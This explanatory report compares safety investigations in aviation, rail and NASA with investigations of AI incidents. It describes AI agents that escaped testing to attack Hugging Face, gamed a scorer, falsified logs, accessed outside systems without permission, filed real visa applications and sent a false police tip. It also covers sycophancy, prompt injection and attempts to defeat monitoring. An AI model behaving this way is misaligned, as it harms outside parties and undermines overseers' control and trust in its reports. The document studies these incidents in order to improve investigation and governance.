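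The railroad studies still can't rule out every other explanation. Congress largely deregulated freight railroads in 1980, and the companies then spent heavily on better track. A railroad with more money to spend could both follow more recommendations and have fewer derailments.

*Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared how earlier successes and failures affected later orbital launches, using records from 1957 to 2004. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes and retained the lessons longer. The records are unusually good because rocket failures are hard to conceal. But a failed launch usually brings an investigation, a redesign and extra attention from managers all at once, so the result does not show how much the investigation contributed.

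### How a safety team calculated its success

Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997, after US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months that killed 841 people. A White House commission had set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years.

The team looked for causes across groups of accidents. AeroSafety World (2007) describes the team's first project, on accidents in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Analysts took ten accident reports from several countries, laid out the events in order, and identified problems, including some that the original investigators might not have stated. They proposed 106 remedies and scored each for effectiveness. A second group then judged which were practical and affordable, and reduced the list to eight safety projects.

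The team estimated the benefit using the same kind of fatality risk measure that IATA now publishes. ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* gives the baseline for 1987–2000: 77 accidents, equivalent to losing everyone on board 43.9 aircraft, in about 118 million departures. Specialists estimated how much of the risk in each past accident a project would have removed.

Suppose one accident killed everyone on board and another killed a quarter of the people on board, so the fractions killed add up to 1.25. If a new warning system would have had a 60% chance of preventing the first accident and a 20% chance of preventing the second, it would have removed 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 from that total, or 52% of the risk.

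The team added up such estimates and concluded that its work had reduced the risk by 73% by 2007. This figure depends on judgements that experts made about past accidents while working in a programme with a target to meet. The same judgements underlie the team's estimate that its projects would cost $540 million and save more than $670 million a year.

The actual record also improved. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that fatality risk fell 83% from 1998 to 2008, and credits the team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Some improvement was likely anyway, because the team started after an unusually bad run of accidents.

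A longer comparison reduces that problem. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents, with deaths equivalent to 13.9 full aircraft. The annual average fell by roughly 81%, from about 3.1 full aircraft in the earlier period to 0.6. Accidents fell by only about half, so the average accident had also become much less deadly. The improvement was real and lasting, but nobody has shown how much of it came from the team's analysis.

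The best evidence that the team's approach helps comes from its follow-up on one remedy, terrain warning systems, which alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground. Analysts learned from voluntary reports that some alerts seemed wrong or overcautious and that pilots were starting to take them less seriously. Counting installed systems would not have revealed this problem. The team worked out two remedies for it, and reports of unnecessary alerts fell.

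### Do companies follow recommendations?

The railroad studies suggest that recommendations matter. For years the NTSB has said that recipients accept about 80% of its recommendations. That is impressive for an agency that cannot compel anyone, but the figure doesn't measure how many hazards have been removed. The NTSB can accept an alternative remedy, and the percentage counts a change to a manual the same as new equipment on every train.

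The percentage also doesn't show delays. After a collision in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB began calling for the technology now known as positive train control, which stops a train if the driver misses a signal. Congress did not require it until 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. The railroads finished installing it on the required lines at the end of 2020, 51 years after the Darien collision.

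A more useful measure would compare accidents at companies that carried out a recommendation with accidents at similar companies that did not. Airlines can respond differently to the same hazard. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways recommended a change to Concorde's water deflectors in 1995, but that Air France had not made it when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

### Would other investigators find the same causes?

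A recommendation is only as good as the finding behind it, so it matters whether another competent team would have reached the same finding. Haunschild and Sullivan had two people sort accident causes and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.87. If chance alone would have produced agreement on 10% of cases, they agreed on about 88%.

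But these two people were sorting conclusions that the NTSB had already written. Their agreement shows that trained readers can interpret a report consistently, not that investigators would write the same report. A proper test would give several teams the same raw evidence and have them work separately. Good studies of this kind seem scarce, and the research Chris Johnson cited in his work on the Mars Climate Orbiter found considerable differences between trained analysts.

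In the public dispute over the Ethiopian 737 MAX crash, investigators agreed about MCAS but not about the crew's role. In the Continental Express case, they agreed about the missing screws but not about management's role. These disputes suggest that investigators agree more easily about broken parts than about organisations. They can't replace a controlled test, though, because the investigators had read one another's arguments and some had interests to defend.

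### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's two space shuttle disasters show how much this difference can matter. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them.

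A presidential commission under William Rogers investigated the joint and the decision to launch. It found that O-ring damage had first appeared in 1981. NASA and the manufacturer had come to accept the damage because each shuttle returned safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this "normalisation of deviance". The commission also criticised the pressure to keep to the launch schedule and the weakness of NASA's safety organisation.

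NASA redesigned the joint, set up a safety office at its headquarters and did not fly the shuttle again until September 1988. The joint never caused another disaster. The organisational reforms were less successful. NASA's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, and budget cuts in the 1990s put the programme under pressure again.

On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business. When they fired a block of foam at a wing panel, it made a hole about 40 centimetres across, showing that such light material could do fatal damage.

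The shuttle's specifications allowed for neither foam strikes nor damaged O-rings. Yet foam had come off on most of the flights for which NASA had good photographs. In October 2002 a piece hit one of Atlantis's boosters, and managers let flights continue. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for photographs of the damaged wing, but managers did not pursue their requests. The investigation board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

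Vaughan advised the board, so its members were likely to look for similarities with Challenger, but the records support the comparison. In both cases, managers had treated repeated damage as evidence of safety when it showed that the shuttle was not working as designed.

NASA completed 87 shuttle missions between the losses of Challenger and Columbia, and 22 more after Columbia. That record is weak evidence of whether either investigation made the shuttle safer overall. If all 135 shuttle flights had carried the same risk, 2 in 135, there would still have been a 27% chance of 87 safe flights in a row and a 72% chance of 22.

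### When investigations seem to help

The evidence that investigations improve safety is strongest when investigators work outside the company and make recommendations to the whole industry. It is also fairly good when they compare accidents with different immediate causes, as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team did. A company that investigates only its own accidents, one at a time, has neither advantage. Most hospitals have used root cause analysis this way, and there is little proof that it made patients safer.

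The speed of an investigation probably matters too, although the studies did not test it. According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, IATA is concerned that delayed investigations are holding back safety improvements. Airlines cannot act on findings they have not received, so the same hazard may remain in other aircraft while investigators finish their report.

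Investigations also seem to help more when someone can test the corrective action and keep checking it. NASA could test the redesigned booster joint before another launch and inspect the used boosters afterwards. It had no similar test for whether a worried engineer could still stop a launch, and successful flights made that question seem less urgent. An outside body would have needed the authority to keep checking whether engineers had that power, long after the Rogers Commission finished its work.

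## How have the causes of AI incidents been investigated so far?

After an incident involving an AI model, investigators can sometimes run the same model again with different instructions to see whether its behaviour changes. They need such tests because nobody programmed the behaviour they are trying to explain. This is close to replaying a decision with one fact changed. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA could test the physical damage by firing a block of foam at a wing panel, but it could not rerun its managers' decisions in this way.

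Uber's engineers chose the one-second delay in the Tempe car's software, and anyone with the code could find it. Most recent AI incidents, however, involve large language models. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, then adjust them further by rewarding the answers or actions they prefer. If the model later flatters people or cheats on a test, investigators can't find out why by reading its code. The cause may lie in the training data, the rewards, the instructions, the tools, the surrounding software or the organisation that ran it. The model may also act differently when it gets the same task twice, so investigators can't conclude much from a single run.

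### A framework for AI agents

An AI agent works on a task by using tools such as a browser or a command line. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from older industries, including aviation's HFACS, to incidents involving agents. It sorts the possible causes into three groups. The table lists each group with the records most likely to help test it.

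| Group | What it covers | Example | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (the code that links the model to users and tools) | In May 2025 a changed system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Documentation of the system, and access to it |
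| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A customer support agent cannot always look up a customer's orders, so it sometimes gives generic advice | Activity logs, and information about the tools |
| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | An agent misunderstands a request | Activity logs, including the agent's written reasoning |

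Suppose a web page contains malicious text that tells an agent to send its user's private data to a stranger, and the agent does so. The cognitive error is treating the text as an instruction. The page is a contextual factor, and a poor filter for incoming text is a system factor. An investigator could check the log to see what the agent read, the agent's reasoning to see how it interpreted the text, and the documentation to see what the filter was supposed to catch. The developer could then improve the filter, and a company using the agent could block the site.

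The cognitive error is usually the direct cause. A system factor is a better candidate for a root cause, because it can affect everyone who uses the agent. But the groups overlap. For example, if developers reward the wrong goal, an analyst could classify that as a flaw in the system or in the task definition.

Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rarely contain the records investigators need. Companies contribute to them voluntarily, and an agent's reasoning or browsing history may be sensitive. Ezell and colleagues recommend including some of this information in incident reports and keeping the rest to share with investigators on request.

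The framework suggests where to look, but an investigator still has to show that a factor made a difference. Unlike HFACS, the framework has no separate levels for supervision or the organisation. Its designers mention organisational practices as the start of the chain, but an analyst who worked through only the three groups could easily miss that a manager had ignored a warning.

### Two companies explain their own faults

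On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company suspected a set of changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had "looked beneficial individually", but together they may have made the model more flattering.

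That hypothesis is about an interaction between changes, so testing them one at a time could not have confirmed it. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions of the model, including the original, and ten changes would take 1,024. OpenAI understandably did not foresee the result, but it had another chance to catch it. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its testers had felt the model was slightly off, and that it had no specific test for flattery before release. In 8D terms, that missing test was the escape point. Adding such a test would protect users even if OpenAI never worked out which changes were responsible.

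Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a different kind of fault in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025. For several weeks users had complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs the models:

- The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic.
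- A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- A change to how the software selected words exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips.

None of these faults came from training. They were hard to find because they affected different users at different times, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. But once the engineers had found the faults, they could correct the software and check the result, much as Ohno's mechanics could check a new strainer.

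### The signals before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No other AI incident has been publicly investigated in as much detail. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the events back to May. The main opportunities to intervene fit the "missed opportunity matrix" in DOE's 2024 standard.

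| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
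| 4–5 July | An internal service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI shut the service down, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Staff detected more suspicious activity and connected it with the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended on 13 July | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began to contain the agents |

The decision of 27 June looks bad now, and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded more quickly to some early signals. To judge the on-call staff fairly, an investigator would need to know how often similar alerts had been harmless. But this alert was no longer ambiguous when the staff gave their advice, because responders had already found the message board and knew that agents were using the service to reach other parts of the network.

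Stopping the run would not necessarily have prevented the attack, which came from tests that OpenAI started more than a week later. It would have helped only if someone had also asked why the agents were behaving this way. OpenAI did respond quickly on 5 July and closed the particular weaknesses that agents had used, but agents in the next tests found another. Similarly, a new relay fixed the valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 but left Babcock & Wilcox's customers exposed to the more general hazard.

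Information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for incident response. According to OpenAI, an internal team had observed message-board activity in May, but these leaders did not see the significance of the message board in early July. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response.

### The causes OpenAI named

One cause was that agents received tasks they could not complete. In May, for example, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to get the files, and a few days later agents with a similar problem began leaving notes for one another.

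The second was reward hacking, in which a model scores well by means its developers did not intend. OpenAI calls this a common problem in training and testing. It also lists persistence as a risk, because persistence is useful in long tasks but can worsen behaviour that conflicts with what the developers want. Communication between agents is also on the list, though OpenAI does not consider it harmful in itself.

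OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It says the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. Engineers can test that claim by running the saved records through those guardrails, but a live system would also have to respond in time.

Ladkin's method requires checking whether a set of causes was sufficient, which helps clarify the role of the impossible tasks. The tests in July used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit security flaws. An estimated 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task demands. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so at least 6,000 probably had impossible tasks, if the runs were spread evenly. Only about 1,200 agents used the message board, so most agents with impossible tasks did not use it, and the tasks were at most a contributing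 cause. The agents also needed a way to communicate, time to use it and a tendency to look for ways around the rules.

That tendency may have come partly from training. OpenAI reports that the research model behind most of the activity was trained while agents could use the unintended message board. If agents that got help from the board earned higher rewards, training could have taught the model to look for such a board, but the timing alone does not show that this happened.

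### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The investigation also found that agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the test's answers. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way. This corrects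 an early account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, which said the agents had wanted to steal the solutions. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

The formal period of the inquiry was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the question about ExploitGym. The agreement excluded, among other things:

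- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked
- whether its planned remedies would be effective

These exclusions cover most of the places an investigator would look for a root cause in DOE's sense. The researchers could explain what the agents did and why the test encouraged it, but they could not examine the training behind the behaviour or the decision to let the June run continue. One OpenAI researcher told them that agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, which could help explain why the agents accepted work from one another, but following that up was out of scope.

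The researchers also could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Blocking access to a dangerous model is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents the most direct tests of why the model misbehaved, unless someone can run it again under strict controls.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. One removal they note concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. They praised the company for sharing more than a thousand unredacted records and letting them question nine of its researchers. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* was more critical and emphasised that OpenAI had set the terms.

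### Can investigators trust an agent's reasoning?

Many AI agents write out their reasoning as they work, and investigators can read it afterwards. Investigators could not ask the drivers at Ladbroke Grove and Elstow what they had been thinking, because the drivers had died. Wijk and colleagues used about 1,300 transcripts, which combine the agents' reasoning with a record of each action, to establish the agents' motive. They also found that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

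A model's written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, and training can make it more so. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI test in which an agent's reasoning set out a plan to cheat. In the same research, penalising models for such reasoning could teach them to hide the cheating. A developer that trains a model not to write about cheating may therefore lose evidence it would need to investigate an incident.

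The record of actions was not completely reliable either, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments intended to fool the scorer rather than human readers, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Agents seemed much less inclined to alter their recorded reasoning, so comparing it with the recorded actions offered a partial check.

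The amount of material was a bigger obstacle. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A three-million-token transcript has roughly 2.2 million words and would take one person about 150 hours to read. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person nearly a century of full-time work.

The researchers therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search and summarise the records, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. This was a weak point because the same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its summaries contained errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and were often written from the viewpoint of the agent under investigation. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was the "very credulous" analysis. The researchers saw no specific case of the model lying, but were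 not confident that they would have noticed.

They checked what they could by hand. They also tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. Because most of the transcripts had gaps, the researchers estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of that activity. This is good evidence of how complete the records were, but little evidence of whether the summaries were right. Investigators could test the summaries by planting known examples of misconduct in a set of transcripts and counting how many the AI readers find and describe accurately. Using models from different companies would also help, though they might miss some of the same things.

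### Testing what caused the behaviour

METR had already set out what a fuller inquiry would need in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, dated 28 July 2026 in its list of publications. In a report that May, METR had documented 44 incidents across several developers. It wants investigators to establish what happened and to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. The paper proposes three kinds of test, according to The Decoder.

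The simplest method is to run the model again in similar situations. Investigators first see how often the behaviour recurs, then change one thing at a time, such as an instruction or a tool. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives two examples. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool but disobeyed when that tool was faulty, which looked like deliberate deception. It stopped disobeying when the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed. Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated on a task by copying in the answers to practice questions. It stopped when it had to state after each step whether it was at risk of cheating.

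These results suggest confusion or poor judgement more than deceit, but they don't rule deceit out. A model willing to cheat might also behave better after a reminder that someone cared about the rule. An investigator would need to test further variations, such as a reminder about something unrelated, to tell deceit from the other explanations.

Investigators who rerun an incident also need enough runs to tell whether a change made a difference. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If investigators changed the instructions and the change had no effect, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing no such actions in ten runs, and a chance of less than 1% in 20 runs. For behaviour that occurs once in 1,000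 runs, they would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%. Reruns are harder still when many agents interact, because a single agent running alone would not reproduce the events at OpenAI.

In METR's second test, investigators would use an AI classifier to search the training data for episodes that resemble the incident and count them. If agents had often cheated during training and received high scores for it, reward hacking would be a much more convincing explanation. But frequent episodes do not necessarily have a large effect on the model, so a count can only suggest a cause.

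The third test, ablation, comes closest to a true counterfactual. Developers remove the suspected part of the training data, train the model again and compare the two versions. If the version trained without the message-board episodes no longer looked for other agents, that would be strong evidence that the episodes had taught the behavior. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so investigators might have to use a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training, and the result might not apply to the original model.

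Researchers can learn something about a model's motives without access to its training data. Redwood Research's November 2026 post *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* reports that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to reward-hack because doing so increases their score. The finding is consistent with what the agents wrote during the Hugging Face incident, but it does not identify the training that produced the tendency.

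Outsiders can also test a developer's corrective actions. OpenAI's plan relies partly on monitoring the reasoning of agents. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, which OpenAI can now fix before another incident exposes them.

Access remains the main difficulty. In November OpenAI announced assessments by METR and three other organisations. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed, and OpenAI will choose which employees another assessor, Apollo Research, can interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In October METR said that outside researchers should ideally have the same access as an employee studying similar questions,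 including to the training code. OpenAI has not said publicly how much of this access METR will get.

### Anthropic searches its own records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

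The misconfiguration passes the counterfactual test, because the models could not have reached those systems without it. It also makes their behaviour easier to understand, since an action that is acceptable in a simulation can be harmful outside one. But it does not explain the AISI case, in which the testers connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard, which protects the public from similar tests, whatever made the model exceed its task.

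Anthropic's search also shows that an investigation can easily miss a case. Anthropic first used AI agents to look through about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how many the search would miss, and Claude did not review any transcripts that the initial scan failed to flag.

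A further review found other unwanted actions, including attempts to get into US government websites. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes one case in which Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to carry out example tasks on random web pages. The model found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which they flagged as spam. The task itself is a likely cause, because it had the model practise on pages that real people used. Anthropic has since dropped some tests and moved others offline. These are strong remedies on the action hierarchy used in hospitals, because they work even if the model's judgement does not improve.

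Anthropic published its assessment of the AISI case alongside an independent report. The four earlier incidents have had less outside scrutiny. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and its use of AI in research, but no report on those incidents, so the public explanation of them still comes mainly from Anthropic.

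## What carries over from older industries to AI incidents?

After an airliner crashes, a government investigator usually publishes the explanation, and the airline and manufacturer only help gather the facts. AI has no equivalent yet. Older industries also relied on other arrangements to learn from failures, such as an agreed list of what to report and some protection for the people who report it. Governments and AI developers have begun to copy most of these, though often only voluntarily.

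| Condition | Who relied on it | Does it exist for AI? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Nuclear operators and carmakers, whose regulators list what they must report | Several definitions, which conflict | Some cover only actual harm |
| Near-miss reporting | Aviation | A voluntary US channel since October 2026 | Often only the developer knows |
| Protection for reporters | Aviation | Under discussion in the US | A candid report can become evidence in court |
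| Preserved evidence | Aviation | Voluntary US guidance | Late detection, privacy and secrecy |
| Repeatable tests | Aviation and carmaking | Yes, if the developer allows access | Models vary between runs and soon go out of use |
| Independent investigators | Aviation and rail | Mostly by invitation | Companies set the terms |
| Power to compel | Nuclear power and carmaking | Some duties to report, but little power to investigate | American politicians disagree about regulation |
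| Follow-up of corrective actions | Nuclear power | Occasional outside tests | Developers decide when a fix is good enough |

### What companies have to report

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed real US visa applications during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them.

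Anthropic reported this to the government itself. Whether a law would have required that report depends on how the law defines an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they differ in how they treat events that could have caused harm but did not. The table also includes a federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act.

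| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Postponed in practice |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
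| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Serious incidents, possibly including attempts to evade control or resist shutdown | 7 days | A bill in the House of Representatives |

Article 73 applies to AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before then.

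California's definition covers four kinds of event. The first two, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception counts even if no one is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

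The visa applications would probably not count under any of these three laws, because nobody suffered serious harm and Hoefer's account mentions no deception. Lawyers could argue either way about the Hugging Face attack. It injured nobody, so in California the answer would depend on whether the agents' attempts to fool an automated scorer amounted to deceiving OpenAI, and on how much they raised the risk of catastrophe.

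The federal bill would cover more. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that it was introduced on 25 June. According to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), companies would report to the Commerce Department, which could fine them up to $2 million. The department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to Congress.

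The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models, which calls for a root cause analysis after a serious incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers using the European Commission's reporting template first describe only what went wrong and the likely cause, then give definitive root causes in the final report. This is sensible because an early explanation can narrow the search. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that the template's open questions may lead to uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

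### Close calls

On 16 October, the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance that comes much closer to aviation's approach. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the Trump administration's current term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). It defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task or on human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also ask companies to report near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

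A simple calculation shows why near misses matter. Suppose agents overstep their limits once in 10,000 tasks, and one in 50 of these events does serious harm. A company that runs 100,000 tasks a month would see ten events a month, but serious harm only about once every five months. A regulator that heard only about serious harm would typically not learn of the problem until about 50 of these events had occurred.

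The definition leaves out actions that an attacker directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the example of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The distinction is useful for judging a model's behaviour but less useful for finding causes. An agent with too much access is dangerous whether an attacker misleads it or it oversteps by itself, so the distinction could put reports of the same weakness in separate files.

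Public databases already include some near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged "harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 815 of the database's incidents and 3,805 reports about them, which editors had matched by hand. Matching takes judgement because reports of the same accident can differ. After a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse, one headline said that 54 workers had needed treatment and another that 24 had gone to hospital. Russo and colleagues built software that suggests likely matches, but it can't determine what counts as one incident. The 20 visa applications could be one failure or 20, and anyone comparing failure rates between companies would need to know which.

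These databases rely heavily on press coverage, so they seldom include near misses inside companies. In aviation, pilots report such events directly to a system run by NASA. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Protection for those who report

Pilots use NASA's reporting system partly because it gives them limited protection from penalties. AI companies have less reason to be candid. As Hoefer points out, a good report sets out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.

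News reports differ on whether American officials want to protect AI companies that report incidents. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up in October, met on 12 November to discuss how to encourage reporting. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious security incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* instead describes options for protecting providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. If CNA's version is right, the companies that build the models might get no protection.

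The Justice Department has meanwhile formed its own task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The task force will also be the department's main contact with the White House group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors will not necessarily see incident reports, but without a rule like aviation's Annex 13, which separates investigation from enforcement, a company's lawyers have to assume that they might.

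Any protection for those who report incidents should have limits. Aviation's protection excludes accidents and crimes, and a company that could erase its liability by filing a report would have less reason to prevent incidents.

### Keeping the evidence

Under the federal guidance, companies should keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what the agents did. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they should also preserve the model's weights and the environment in which it ran, as far as an investigation needs them. Investigators need the weights to run the model again under changed conditions, because a log only records what the model did the first time.

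Late detection makes this harder. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police arrived in July. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic found it in late September and told the police in early October. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) cites delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months in detecting incidents and notifying those affected. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in faster detection, but the Philadelphia case supports his concern. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the logs of the tip before finding it.

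Automatic monitoring will miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Outsiders therefore need an easy way to tell a company that its agent has done something odd. Longer logs would also help, but they may contain users' private data, and researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes identify people in data that companies thought they had anonymized.

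An AI agent's record may also include its own explanation of what it did. Parnes argues that investigators should treat it as a claim, not as evidence. That is a little too strong, since investigators also learn from pilots and signalmen who may be mistaken or protecting themselves. But they need independent evidence to check the agent's explanation against. In the visa case, the State Department's records could show when each application arrived and what it contained, whatever the model wrote. The receiving organisation may therefore hold the best evidence, which is another reason to notify it quickly.

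### Models that change before the inquiry ends

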